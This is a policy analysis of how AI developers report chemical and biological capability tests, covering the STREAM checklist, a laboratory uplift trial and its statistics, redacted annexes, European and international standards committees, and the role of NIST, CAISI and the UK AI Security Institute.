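Developers pay for some of the experts' work. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with Anthropic's model. Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial at the other six companies it examined, so in mid-2025 Anthropic was the obvious customer among the seven for an expert who wanted this kind of work. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments, discloses whether it took money, and refuses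 any payment that depends on the results. Those are good terms, but they don't remove the wish to be invited back.

Experts have reasons to exaggerate as well. Someone who has spent a career on pandemics will tend to see them as the gravest danger, and public concern often brings the field more funding. Working virologists may instead play down the danger, because alarm about AI could bring new restrictions on their research. Experts from government often have a habit of secrecy, because they may lose a clearance or a job for revealing too much but usually face no penalty for withholding a harmless detail. These experts are well suited to identifying hazards, but somebody else should be able to question what they want to withhold.

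Requiring security clearances shrinks the pool further and can distort a study. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that some organisations might limit a trial to participants with clearances or to their own employees. People with clearances may know far more about weapons than the attackers they stand in for, and AI company staff may be unusually good at using AI.

The experts also disagree about how to do the studies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that such studies can't rely on traditional statistical significance and should combine numbers with observations of how people worked.

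In the Hong trial, the success rate without AI was 6.6%. Starting from that rate, a trial with a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise would need about 53 people in each group, by the usual approximation. A trial with the same chance of detecting a doubling would need about 530 in each group, and each person would need weeks of laboratory time. Requiring high statistical power is therefore feasible if only a fivefold rise is worrying, but close to impossible if a doubling is.

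### Why nuclear weapons need different arrangements

In biology, scientists publish much of the relevant research, and a non-profit can hire biologists, write questions and run a trial without handling state secrets. No law draws a clear line between safe and hazardous details, so experts have to judge case by case. Other laws can still restrict such trials. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers, an imaginary developer explains that export controls would have limited which nationalities it could recruit for a comparison group, and that approval would have taken 6 to 12 months.

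The US Atomic Energy Act treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. An evaluator without clearance can't safely write realistic questions, and most of a developer's staff couldn't lawfully see the answers. The main obstacle for a nuclear attacker is getting fissile material, which is scarce and guarded, so a high score on weapons physics may imply less additional harm than a similar score on laboratory biology.

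A convener can therefore ask several independent groups to draft and criticise the rules for biological reports. For nuclear reports, government specialists will have to write and mark the tests, and the public may learn little beyond who ran the test, how they checked it and what they concluded. Chemistry is closer to biology, since much of its literature is open. STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, and a developer that used its form to report a test of a model's nuclear capabilities would have to leave many fields blank.

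### How STREAM came about

STREAM builds on an earlier checklist by Righetti for analysing reports on CBRN tests. Three lead authors separately expanded the checklist, then merged their drafts. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies, who had experience of transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or research on misuse. Five people then used a near-final version to score two published reports, and this exposed wording that readers understood differently.

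The drafters asked AI companies and evaluators how much work the standard would cause, and asked biosecurity experts, evaluators and people familiar with testing at the large developers what would be unsafe to publish. This is a sensible way to use parties with a conflict of interest. But while McCaslin and colleagues say they changed or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive, they don't list those criteria, identify which sector objected, or break down the 23 by sector. An official process should publish a list of the deleted items and the kind of reason for each, because a company could also call something "too sensitive" when it would simply rather not report it.

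The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. The last column shows where its text expressly allows a developer to shorten or withhold details.

| Group | What the report must state | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The likely attacker, the type of agent and the ability that the test measures | |
| Threat | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks a worrying ability, and when the developer set them | |
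| Threat | An example question and answer, and whether they are typical | Hazardous parts of both |
| Test and grading | The number of questions, and how the developer chose them if it used only some | |
| Test and grading | The answer format, the scoring and any change to the designer's method | |
| Test and grading | Who wrote the answer key and how they checked it | |
| Test and grading | Human graders: their qualifications, employers, number and recruitment | Identities |
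| Test and grading | Human graders: their instructions, whether they knew whose answers they marked, and how they settled differences | Parts of the instructions |
| Test and grading | Human graders: how far they agreed | |
| Test and grading | AI grader: the model and any changes to it | |
| Test and grading | AI grader: its instructions and how it produced scores | Parts of the instructions |
| Test and grading | AI grader: whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or another AI grader | |
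| Getting the model to perform | The version tested and how it differs from the released one | |
| Getting the model to perform | The safeguards in place and any attempts to get round them | Methods that would help an attacker |
| Getting the model to perform | Prompts, tools, extra training and limits on time or computing | Sensitive methods |
| Results | The most relevant scores, usually the average and the best | |
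| Results | The uncertainty and the number of runs | |
| Results | Scores under other conditions, such as weaker safeguards | |
| Comparison | People: their number, qualifications and recruitment | |
| Comparison | People: their scores, and how their test differed from the model's | |
| Comparison | People: their time, resources and motivation | |
| Comparison | No people: why the developer left them out | |
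| Comparison | No people: what else readers can compare the score with | |
| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk and the evidence behind it | |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand | |
| Interpretation | How performance may improve in the coming months | |
| Interpretation | How long staff had to consider the results before release | |
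| Interpretation | Notable disagreements and how the developer handled them | Sensitive details |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. For instance, a test with human graders and a human comparison group has to meet 23. Meeting the minimum version of a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns a whole point. On the safeguards criterion, a developer gets half a point for saying which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to bypass them. For the full point, it must also say how much effort testers put in, for example in hours.

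McCaslin and colleagues prefer partial redaction to leaving material out entirely. In one sample answer, they black out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but keep the structure of the question, the approximate length of the missing text and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. Readers can still see that the model had to produce a long, detailed protocol, without the answer revealing much to an attacker. If a developer has to leave out more, it can rely on a statement from a third party that has seen the details. It may do this even for criteria with nothing in the last column, if it reasonably believes publication would be harmful.

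### What happened when its authors applied it

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared the three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The reports came out before it did, so the comparison measured how far practice was from the standard rather than whether anyone had broken a promise. Usually two of the researchers scored each test separately, then all three resolved any disagreements and invited the companies to object to the scores.

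Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and seven were met by none. The researchers found no example questions, no full account of how testers had drawn out the models' abilities, and no clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusions. The reporting on individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

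One of their cases shows how an omission can hide progress. OpenAI's report gave o1 and the newer o3 the same score, 59%, on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one right answer from a list. SecureBio later ran a harder version in which a model had to find all the right answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached its ceiling. A reader of the original report could reasonably have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

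Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether answering them required simple facts or planning.

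Anthropic could have filled all of these gaps without publishing anything dangerous. The answer format and the experts' scores are harmless, and it could have redacted its example. As of October 2025, version 1 was still the latest version of the standard.

### One trial, two honest headlines

The Hong trial is a good test of what a standard for trials with people would need. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had access to current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before the work began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group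 (5.2%) completed all three.

So few people succeeded that the results are weak evidence of whether AI helps. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

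An honest author could correctly report this trial as either "AI gave novices no significant help in completing virus-production tasks" or "AI may make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks". The first wording would suit a developer about to release a model, and the second would suit an evaluator seeking money for a larger trial. The usual name for such research, "uplift", also favours one reading, although the uplift on this trial's main outcome was −1.4 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as its main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

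The following fields would make either headline hard to misuse:

| Field | Hong and colleagues' answer | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, registered in advance | All three core tasks: 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without | Presenting the 1.42 estimate as the main result |
| Analyses chosen afterwards | The pooled estimate | Treating it as equally strong evidence |
| Uncertainty | 0.74 to 2.62 | Reporting 1.42 as a settled figure |
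| Chance of detecting a real effect | About 36% if AI doubled the odds of success | Reading "no significant difference" as "no help" |
| Success rate without AI | 6.6% for the core tasks, 55.3% for growing cells | Quoting a ratio that could mean 3 extra successes per 100 people or 23 |
| Participants | Novices working alone | Applying the result to trained people or teams |
| Models and safeguards | Mid-2025 models without safety classifiers | Applying the result to a newer model, or crediting the safeguards |
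| Steps left out | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together | Treating the tasks as a complete weapons process |
| Funders and their role | Two funders, each with a seat on the board that approved publication | Assuming that nobody with an interest had a say |

One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, and nothing in the paper suggests that they softened it, but readers should still know about the seats.

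STREAM's main criteria cover several of these fields, such as the model version, the safeguards and the uncertainty. Its preliminary guidance on trials with people adds recruitment, training in using AI, steps to prevent cheating, and what the study was too small to show. For the rest, drafters could borrow from CONSORT, the checklist for reporting medical trials that Hong and colleagues followed.

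The fields still don't show whether the result is alarming, because that depends on how officials define the alarm level. A rough 95% interval for the difference on the main outcome runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. If the alarm level is a rise of 15 points, the trial is reassuring about completing the core tasks. If it is a doubling, the trial can't rule that out, because the interval for the pooled ratio extends past 2. A ratio seems the better choice where many people might try and even one success would be a disaster, but a drafter should have domain experts debate the choice before anyone has results to defend. A developer that releases a model in late 2026 can cite the trial only as evidence about models more than a year older.

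### A public summary and a restricted annex

Some chemical and biological tests contain details that nobody should publish. The usual solution is to split the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), starts from a presumption of openness and distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the model's developer. Under the guidance, evaluators should withhold CBRN datasets with dangerous content, techniques for defeating safeguards, and enough test questions to keep them out of later training data. When they withhold a dataset, they should publish an account of how they created and checked it and what it contains in general terms, perhaps with invented examples.

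A split report on the trial with 20 biology students in each group might look like this:

| Subject | Public summary | Restricted annex for a government agency | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The type of attacker and why the chosen procedure matters, in general terms | The full scenario and the experts' reasoning | As much as it needs to improve safeguards |
| Trial | Group sizes, comparison group, success rates, uncertainty and alarm level | Records for each participant, without names | Results and methods |
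| Test questions | Who wrote them, how others checked them, and a redacted example | All questions and answers | Overall scores, but no answers to questions that evaluators will reuse |
| Safeguards | Whether testers got round them and how long it took | The methods that worked | The same methods, so that it can fix the weaknesses |

The entry on answers follows SecureBio's practice. SecureBio doesn't share the answers to its private tests with companies and reports only overall scores, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

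A developer may want a larger annex than safety requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also sorts information into three levels: public, trusted networks and private. It recommends publishing the participants' profiles, the study's limits and the main findings, but withholding the detailed methods of uplift studies from the public. However, the researchers in the Hong trial, which the Forum helped to fund, published their success criteria, the rules for each group and their statistical methods after a board that included a Forum representative had weighed the risks. A rule should therefore assign details to the annex according to how much they would help an attacker, not according to the type of study.

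The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the details of the test give away less, and readers need those details to check the claim. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer might publish little beyond the overall risk level. That may be necessary, but it gives the developer the most control over the details when the results are most worrying. The government agency should get the full annex by a fixed date, whatever the result.

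Each gap in the public summary should come with a short notice saying what kind of information was withheld, why, who has seen it, whether it affects the conclusion, and when someone will review the decision. SecureBio already states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and does not let developers redact results for being unfavourable. The Forum suggests that evaluators might share a specific model weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit on withholding would suit many entries in an annex, but not a description of how to overcome a step in making a weapon.

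### Secrecy and weak work

One objection to a restricted annex is that a developer could use it to hide a bad test. The developer could run a small trial with the wrong comparison group, call the details hazardous and publish a confident summary.

But most of the information that exposes a bad test isn't hazardous. Twenty-one of STREAM's 28 criteria don't expressly allow developers to withhold anything, including those on the number of questions, the uncertainty and the comparison group. A rule can require developers to publish these items without exception. The developer in the objection would then have to publish its group sizes and say what the other students could use, which is enough for any statistician to see that the trial was weak.

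Outsiders still can't judge the quality of the hazardous material itself, so they can't find out if the questions are about the wrong step or an easy one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI institutes keep a secure register where researchers file their plans, and that independent reviewers examine the methods before anyone collects data. Early review matters because reviewers will find it harder to call a test inadequate once they have seen a reassuring result and a release date is approaching.

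STREAM's third-party statement protects less than this. It normally comes after the test, the developer can choose who gives it, and the standard sets few requirements for its content. Under a binding rule, the government should choose the reviewer and set the questions, which should include whether the test covered a step that is a real obstacle, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the annex supports the public summary. The reviewer must be free to publish a "no" to any of these without explaining the hazardous details.

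This doesn't fully answer the objection. The reviewer will come from the same small pool as the people who wrote the test, and may have worked with them. In biology, a second reviewer from another country's institute would help. Governments may not share nuclear information even with allies, so the public has to rely on officials checking other officials. The rule can at least limit what a developer may claim in such cases. If the public part of a report can't support the sentence "does not meaningfully help", the developer should have to replace it with the name of the agency that reviewed the evidence and what it concluded.

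## Standards bodies and government measurement institutes

STREAM is a careful checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, but no company has to follow it. If a standards body had published the same list, a law could have made it binding by referring to it. A government measurement institute could have given it some official weight from the start. But standards bodies are slow, and many of the people who write their standards come from companies. The institutes are faster but depend on the politicians who oversee them.

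### From proposal to publication

Two committees do much of the formal work on AI standards. SC 42 belongs to ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, which set it up in June 2021. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote in both committees and appoint experts to draft the text. The table gives the main stages, with the usual times under ISO and IEC rules.

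| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a project, and the others vote on whether to start it | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts write the text and revise it until they broadly agree | Months, often more than a year |
| Committee comments | National bodies comment, and the experts respond | 8 weeks or more per round |
| Enquiry | National bodies consult at home, then vote and comment on a nearly finished text | 12 weeks, plus time to deal with comments |
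| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | The standards body issues the document, usually for sale | A few weeks |

ISO normally allows a project 18, 24 or 36 months in total. European standards take six years on average, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four.

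CEN and CENELEC have similar stages. During their enquiry, any stakeholder in a member country may comment on the draft, even without belonging to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By then, the experts have already settled the structure and most of the wording.

A harmonised standard, which supports an EU law, requires extra steps before and after drafting. The European Commission first requests the standard, and officials later check the finished text against the law. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then is a company that follows the standard presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may withdraw the citation.

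The Commission requested the first AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025, but they were delayed, partly by a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says large American companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt the standard for quality management, and that the argument took more than a year. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. In a capability report, a developer using the first definition could in principle report a low risk from a model that helps people make a virus, if it didn't expect the harm to affect the company.

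JTC 21 wrote its own text instead. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. It was the first harmonised standard for AI and took about three years and five months from the original request.

None of this work produces a standard for capability reports. The European Commission's current request to JTC 21 covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Those articles concern high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Developers' duties to test general-purpose models and document the results are in Articles 53 and 55, which the request does not cover. Developers may rely on the EU code until a harmonised standard appears, so the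 code could remain in use for a long time. If the Commission requested such a standard at the end of 2026 and met its proposed four-year average, the standard would arrive around the end of 2030.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other members' posts identified, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. This produced 143 names:

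| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. For most European companies, the search found only one.

Consultants have more reason than civil servants to report their membership online, because advertising their expertise wins them clients. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every name, but sees no reason to suspect bias in who reports membership this way. Digi.no's opinion piece *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* is an example of such advertising. Its author mentions sitting on JTC 21 and leading a Norwegian group on the standards,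 while urging clients to carry on preparing for the AI Act. The author is open about both roles, but a consultant who wasn't selling this expertise would have less reason to mention the committee.

The missing names could change the result. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies would be between 39%, if none of the 57 missing people belonged to that group, and 68%, if all of them did. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the number of experts at more than 300, which would widen the range further.

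The Commission's own account of who takes part has changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still provided most of the participants, and defended this by arguing that standards are highly technical. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or how the group defined an independent.

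That definition could explain most of the disagreement. By Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures, 62% of the people did not work directly for a company. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, both sides could be describing much the same committee. The Commission can't settle this from the membership list, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A convener can avoid this argument by publishing every participant's employer and, for consultants, the clients with a stake in the text.

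### Who pays, and why companies send people

Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels, and their employers pay for their time. For a large company, this cost is small compared with having to change its products. The company can also join the national body in each country where it has an office. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made similar points, apparently in consensus, before the expert realised they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described a milder case, in which experts from different countries defended a comment by the company they all worked for.

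Being present early also helps, because a working group often begins with an open call for text, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, points out that the closer the standard is to a company's policy, the more easily the company can comply. Few people may be there to object. An officer of one national AI committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

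Consultancies also attend because they can sell advice on a standard they saw before their competitors. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies also pay some consultancies to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants don't have to declare such clients publicly.

The EU funds some of the other participants. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. The groups have no vote on the final text but do have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

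Money doesn't remove every obstacle. An expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. European funding also does little for groups that want to influence SC 42, where some of the text originates. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. In early 2025 a Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42, and employees of companies such as Nvidia and Fujitsu led working groups. A consumer group that wanted to follow a text from the beginning would need to attend both committees.

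### What the procedure rewards

A standards committee needs broad agreement, which is easiest to get by making the text more general. An expert who sits on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC texts often remain recommendations because requirements cost industry a lot of money. In a standard on uplift trials, "the developer should describe the comparison group" would probably pass more easily than "the developer shall state how many people had only a search engine". A recommendation is little use in a harmonised standard, because a company must meet definite requirements to be presumed compliant.

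Committees also tend to prescribe a process instead of a result. A standard might require a developer to have a documented procedure for choosing tests, and the developer could follow that procedure and still choose easy tests. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said this focus makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, by contrast, calls for tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When officials reviewed the AI drafts in February 2025, one of their main concerns was how detailed the requirements were.

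Standards bodies also want their texts to be accepted internationally, because companies don't want a different test for each market. International acceptance is useful for capability reports, since the same few developers release the same models almost everywhere. But seeking it gives each country's delegates a reason to remove anything their own companies or government would dislike.

Standards bodies earn money by selling documents, which gives them a reason to keep drafts private. The Commission refuses public access to JTC 21's preparatory documents partly because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards that it has cited, not drafts or minutes. Under that reading,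 the public can't find out who argued for the weak parts of a finished standard.

It remains undecided whether the same public interest might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that the court had not ruled on the matter. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) asked the Commission to act on it, though such requests are not binding.

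Formal procedure still has advantages that informal groups lack. Experts must deal with the comments from an enquiry, and members can look up how they did so. STREAM's drafters, by contrast, never published a list of the criteria they dropped as too sensitive. A national body can also appeal if it thinks a committee broke the rules, an option that reviewers who disagree with an informal group don't have. And once the Commission cites a standard, a company that follows it knows its legal position, which a non-profit's checklist can't offer. Formal procedure suits the parts of a reporting standard that change slowly, such as definitions or the way to state uncertainty. It is less useful for a list of current tests, which could be out of date before the final vote.

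### NIST's zero drafts

NIST, the US measurement institute, is trying to shorten the first part of this process. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are nearly complete proposals for a standards committee to take up. NIST asks the public for suggestions and chooses a topic. It then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it and submits it as a proposal for a formal standard.

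NIST's zero-draft method lets people contribute without joining a committee. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a NIST presentation by Dunietz, lists sources of advice that include emails, listening sessions organised by outside groups, a working group on standards and NIST's AI consortium. Submissions go on the public record, so anyone can compare a company's request with the next draft, which the public cannot do with JTC 21 working drafts.

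But NIST gives up control at the end. The draft on testing and evaluation will go to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If that committee proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. A company that loses an argument in the public round can try again in both committees, where it may have more allies and fewer observers.

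NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the testing draft is deliberately general. It distinguishes terms that people often confuse. For example, "evaluation" is any documented judgement of whether a system meets stated criteria, while "testing" is one way of making that judgement, using a specified, repeatable procedure. The *Outline* also warns that results will often be probabilities and that whoever receives them needs to know this. NIST considers the methods too unsettled to prescribe, so it leaves them to an appendix and lets each organisation set its own objectives.

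A developer could follow such a framework in the case of the 20 biology students and still choose the comparison group that suits it. The framework would be more useful as a shared vocabulary for a stricter rule. NIST's other zero draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, may be closer to a reporting standard because it lists fields a document should or could contain. NIST published a full version in July 2026 and took comments until mid-September. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July, almost a year after comments closed in September 2025. If NIST submits the testing draft in early 2027 and SC 42 keeps to its usual time limits, the standard will appear between mid-2028 and early 2030.

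### What the developers' association asked for

In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models. The argument is sound, because a single text for both narrow and general-purpose models would probably be too vague for the general-purpose ones. The maker of a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays can list what to test, since the program has one kind of input and a known purpose. Nobody can list everything a chatbot might be able to do, and a few of its possible abilities could cause irreversible harm.

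The Forum suggested its own technical reports as a source for the guidance. Those reports let developers decide what access outsiders get, so NIST would need to use the helpful descriptions of testing without adopting that discretion. The Forum also asked for clear procedures for finding and involving domain experts, with laboratory scientists as well as AI researchers judging biological risks. Following such procedures would cost the Forum's members some money and improve their tests.

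The Frontier Model Forum's request about "marginal risk" needs more care. It wants evaluators, in many cases, to compare a model's risk with that of other available applications and resources, including tools that don't use AI. In the invented student trial, 9 of 20 students succeeded with the model and 6 of 20 with a search engine, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If the comparison group could use a rival's chatbot and 8 succeeded, the uplift would fall to 5 points, even though the new model's results would be unchanged. If every developer used its competitors' models as the baseline, each could report a small addition to the risk while all of them together raised it substantially. A standard could allow comparison with a rival's model as long as the report also gives the comparison with a search engine.

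### Guidance on automated tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that works most closely with frontier developers. In early 2026 it asked for public comment on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarks that software runs and grades. The guide shaped a document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU, was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

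NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego and the list of agreed practices and open questions that followed in February. By July the network had finished its first full guide, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented alongside a meeting in Seoul. The process took seven months, far less than a formal standard takes. But the guide has no legal force, and an evaluator who disagrees with it has no national vote or appeals process to turn to.

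The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is written for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends that they first define what they want to measure, then check whether the chosen test measures it. They should also check whether leading models already score too high for the test to distinguish between them, which may have happened with the easier version of SecureBio's virology test. If software grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human grades.

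According to the guide, evaluators giving two models "the same test" should always mark the answers in the same way, but need not always ask the questions in the same way. If the aim is to learn the most that each model can do, the models may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits one may understate the other's ability. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. A reporting rule could adopt this almost unchanged, so that readers could see whether a low score came after one attempt or fifty.

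The guide excludes much of what governments worry about most. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), studies of human uplift or the interpretation of results. The invented student trial is therefore out of scope, as is the question of whether a 15-point rise is alarming. The network plans to cover agents next. Ten governments probably managed to agree in only seven months because they chose a narrow and fairly uncontroversial subject, so agreeing on uplift may take longer.

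NIST is also working on a broader text, NIST AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the August 2026 draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. The method could help a hospital choose software, but it is less helpful for comparing frontier developers because it produces a different evaluation for each organisation.

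### The American and British institutes

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from an AI news outlet funded mostly by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, describes CAISI as of mid-2026 as skilled but with little power. No developer or federal agency has to act on its findings. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted the model's export, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

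Political interference also affected CAISI's leadership and publications. In April 2026 the White House removed the office's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down part of a web page on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without saying why. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two sources said that testing continued, so the agreements may still be in effect.

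NIST issued draft guidance in July and August despite the ban on publishing assessments, but the ban leaves CAISI in a weaker position to write reporting rules. A public institute can show that a proposed format works by publishing its own test results in that format, which makes it harder for developers to call the format impractical. CAISI can't do this while its assessments stay unpublished, and outsiders can't see whether it follows its own advice.

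Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan, so AISI would have a little under $90 million. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI finds more, but companies may leave out findings that a government wants to keep secret, and CAISI may do more work of that kind.

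AISI also has better connections within its own government. For example, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency. These links help its findings reach people who can act on them, but they make it easier for ministers to influence the institute. Even with excellent staff, an institute is not independent of the developers it relies on for access or the ministers it relies on for money.

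Two proposals in Congress would strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish it in law and raise its funding to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license and oversee outside auditors. Legal status would make the office harder to abolish quickly, and more money would pay for more tests. To make CAISI a dependable author of reporting standards, Congress would also need to let it publish its methods and results, except for hazardous details, without approval from political appointees.

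### A standing taskforce for Europe

One proposal tried to combine the legal recognition of formal committees with the speed of the institutes. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by researchers at the think tanks RAND and Interface, suggested a permanent group of vetted experts within the bodies that the EU AI Act creates. The group would regularly update standards for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI), for example every 12 months, or sooner if something urgent came up.

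Its standards would aim at four qualities:

- Internal validity: the result reflects what the model did in the test, not a flaw in the method.
- External validity: the result says something about use outside the test.
- Reproducibility: another team gets a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions.
- Portability: different organisations can run the test on their own equipment without rebuilding it.

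The choice of host would determine who could join the group. One option was the act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers. The other was the act's advisory forum, which could include industry experts and already has a permanent seat for CEN, so the group's work might inform formal standards. For a rule on capability reports, the panel seems the better host. Under Paskov and colleagues' proposal, company experts could still advise the group from outside, and developers would commit to giving the group documents and access to models.

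Paskov and colleagues warned that government salaries might not attract good people, that conflict-of-interest checks and the need for consensus might slow the group down, and that extra paperwork might discourage new evaluators. They also warned that a standard might make people believe the risks were under control when they weren't. Another weakness of the proposal is that the same group would write the standards, approve the evaluators and audit their results. If the group chose a poor method, it would have to find its own mistake, and a company that won the group over would influence all three jobs.

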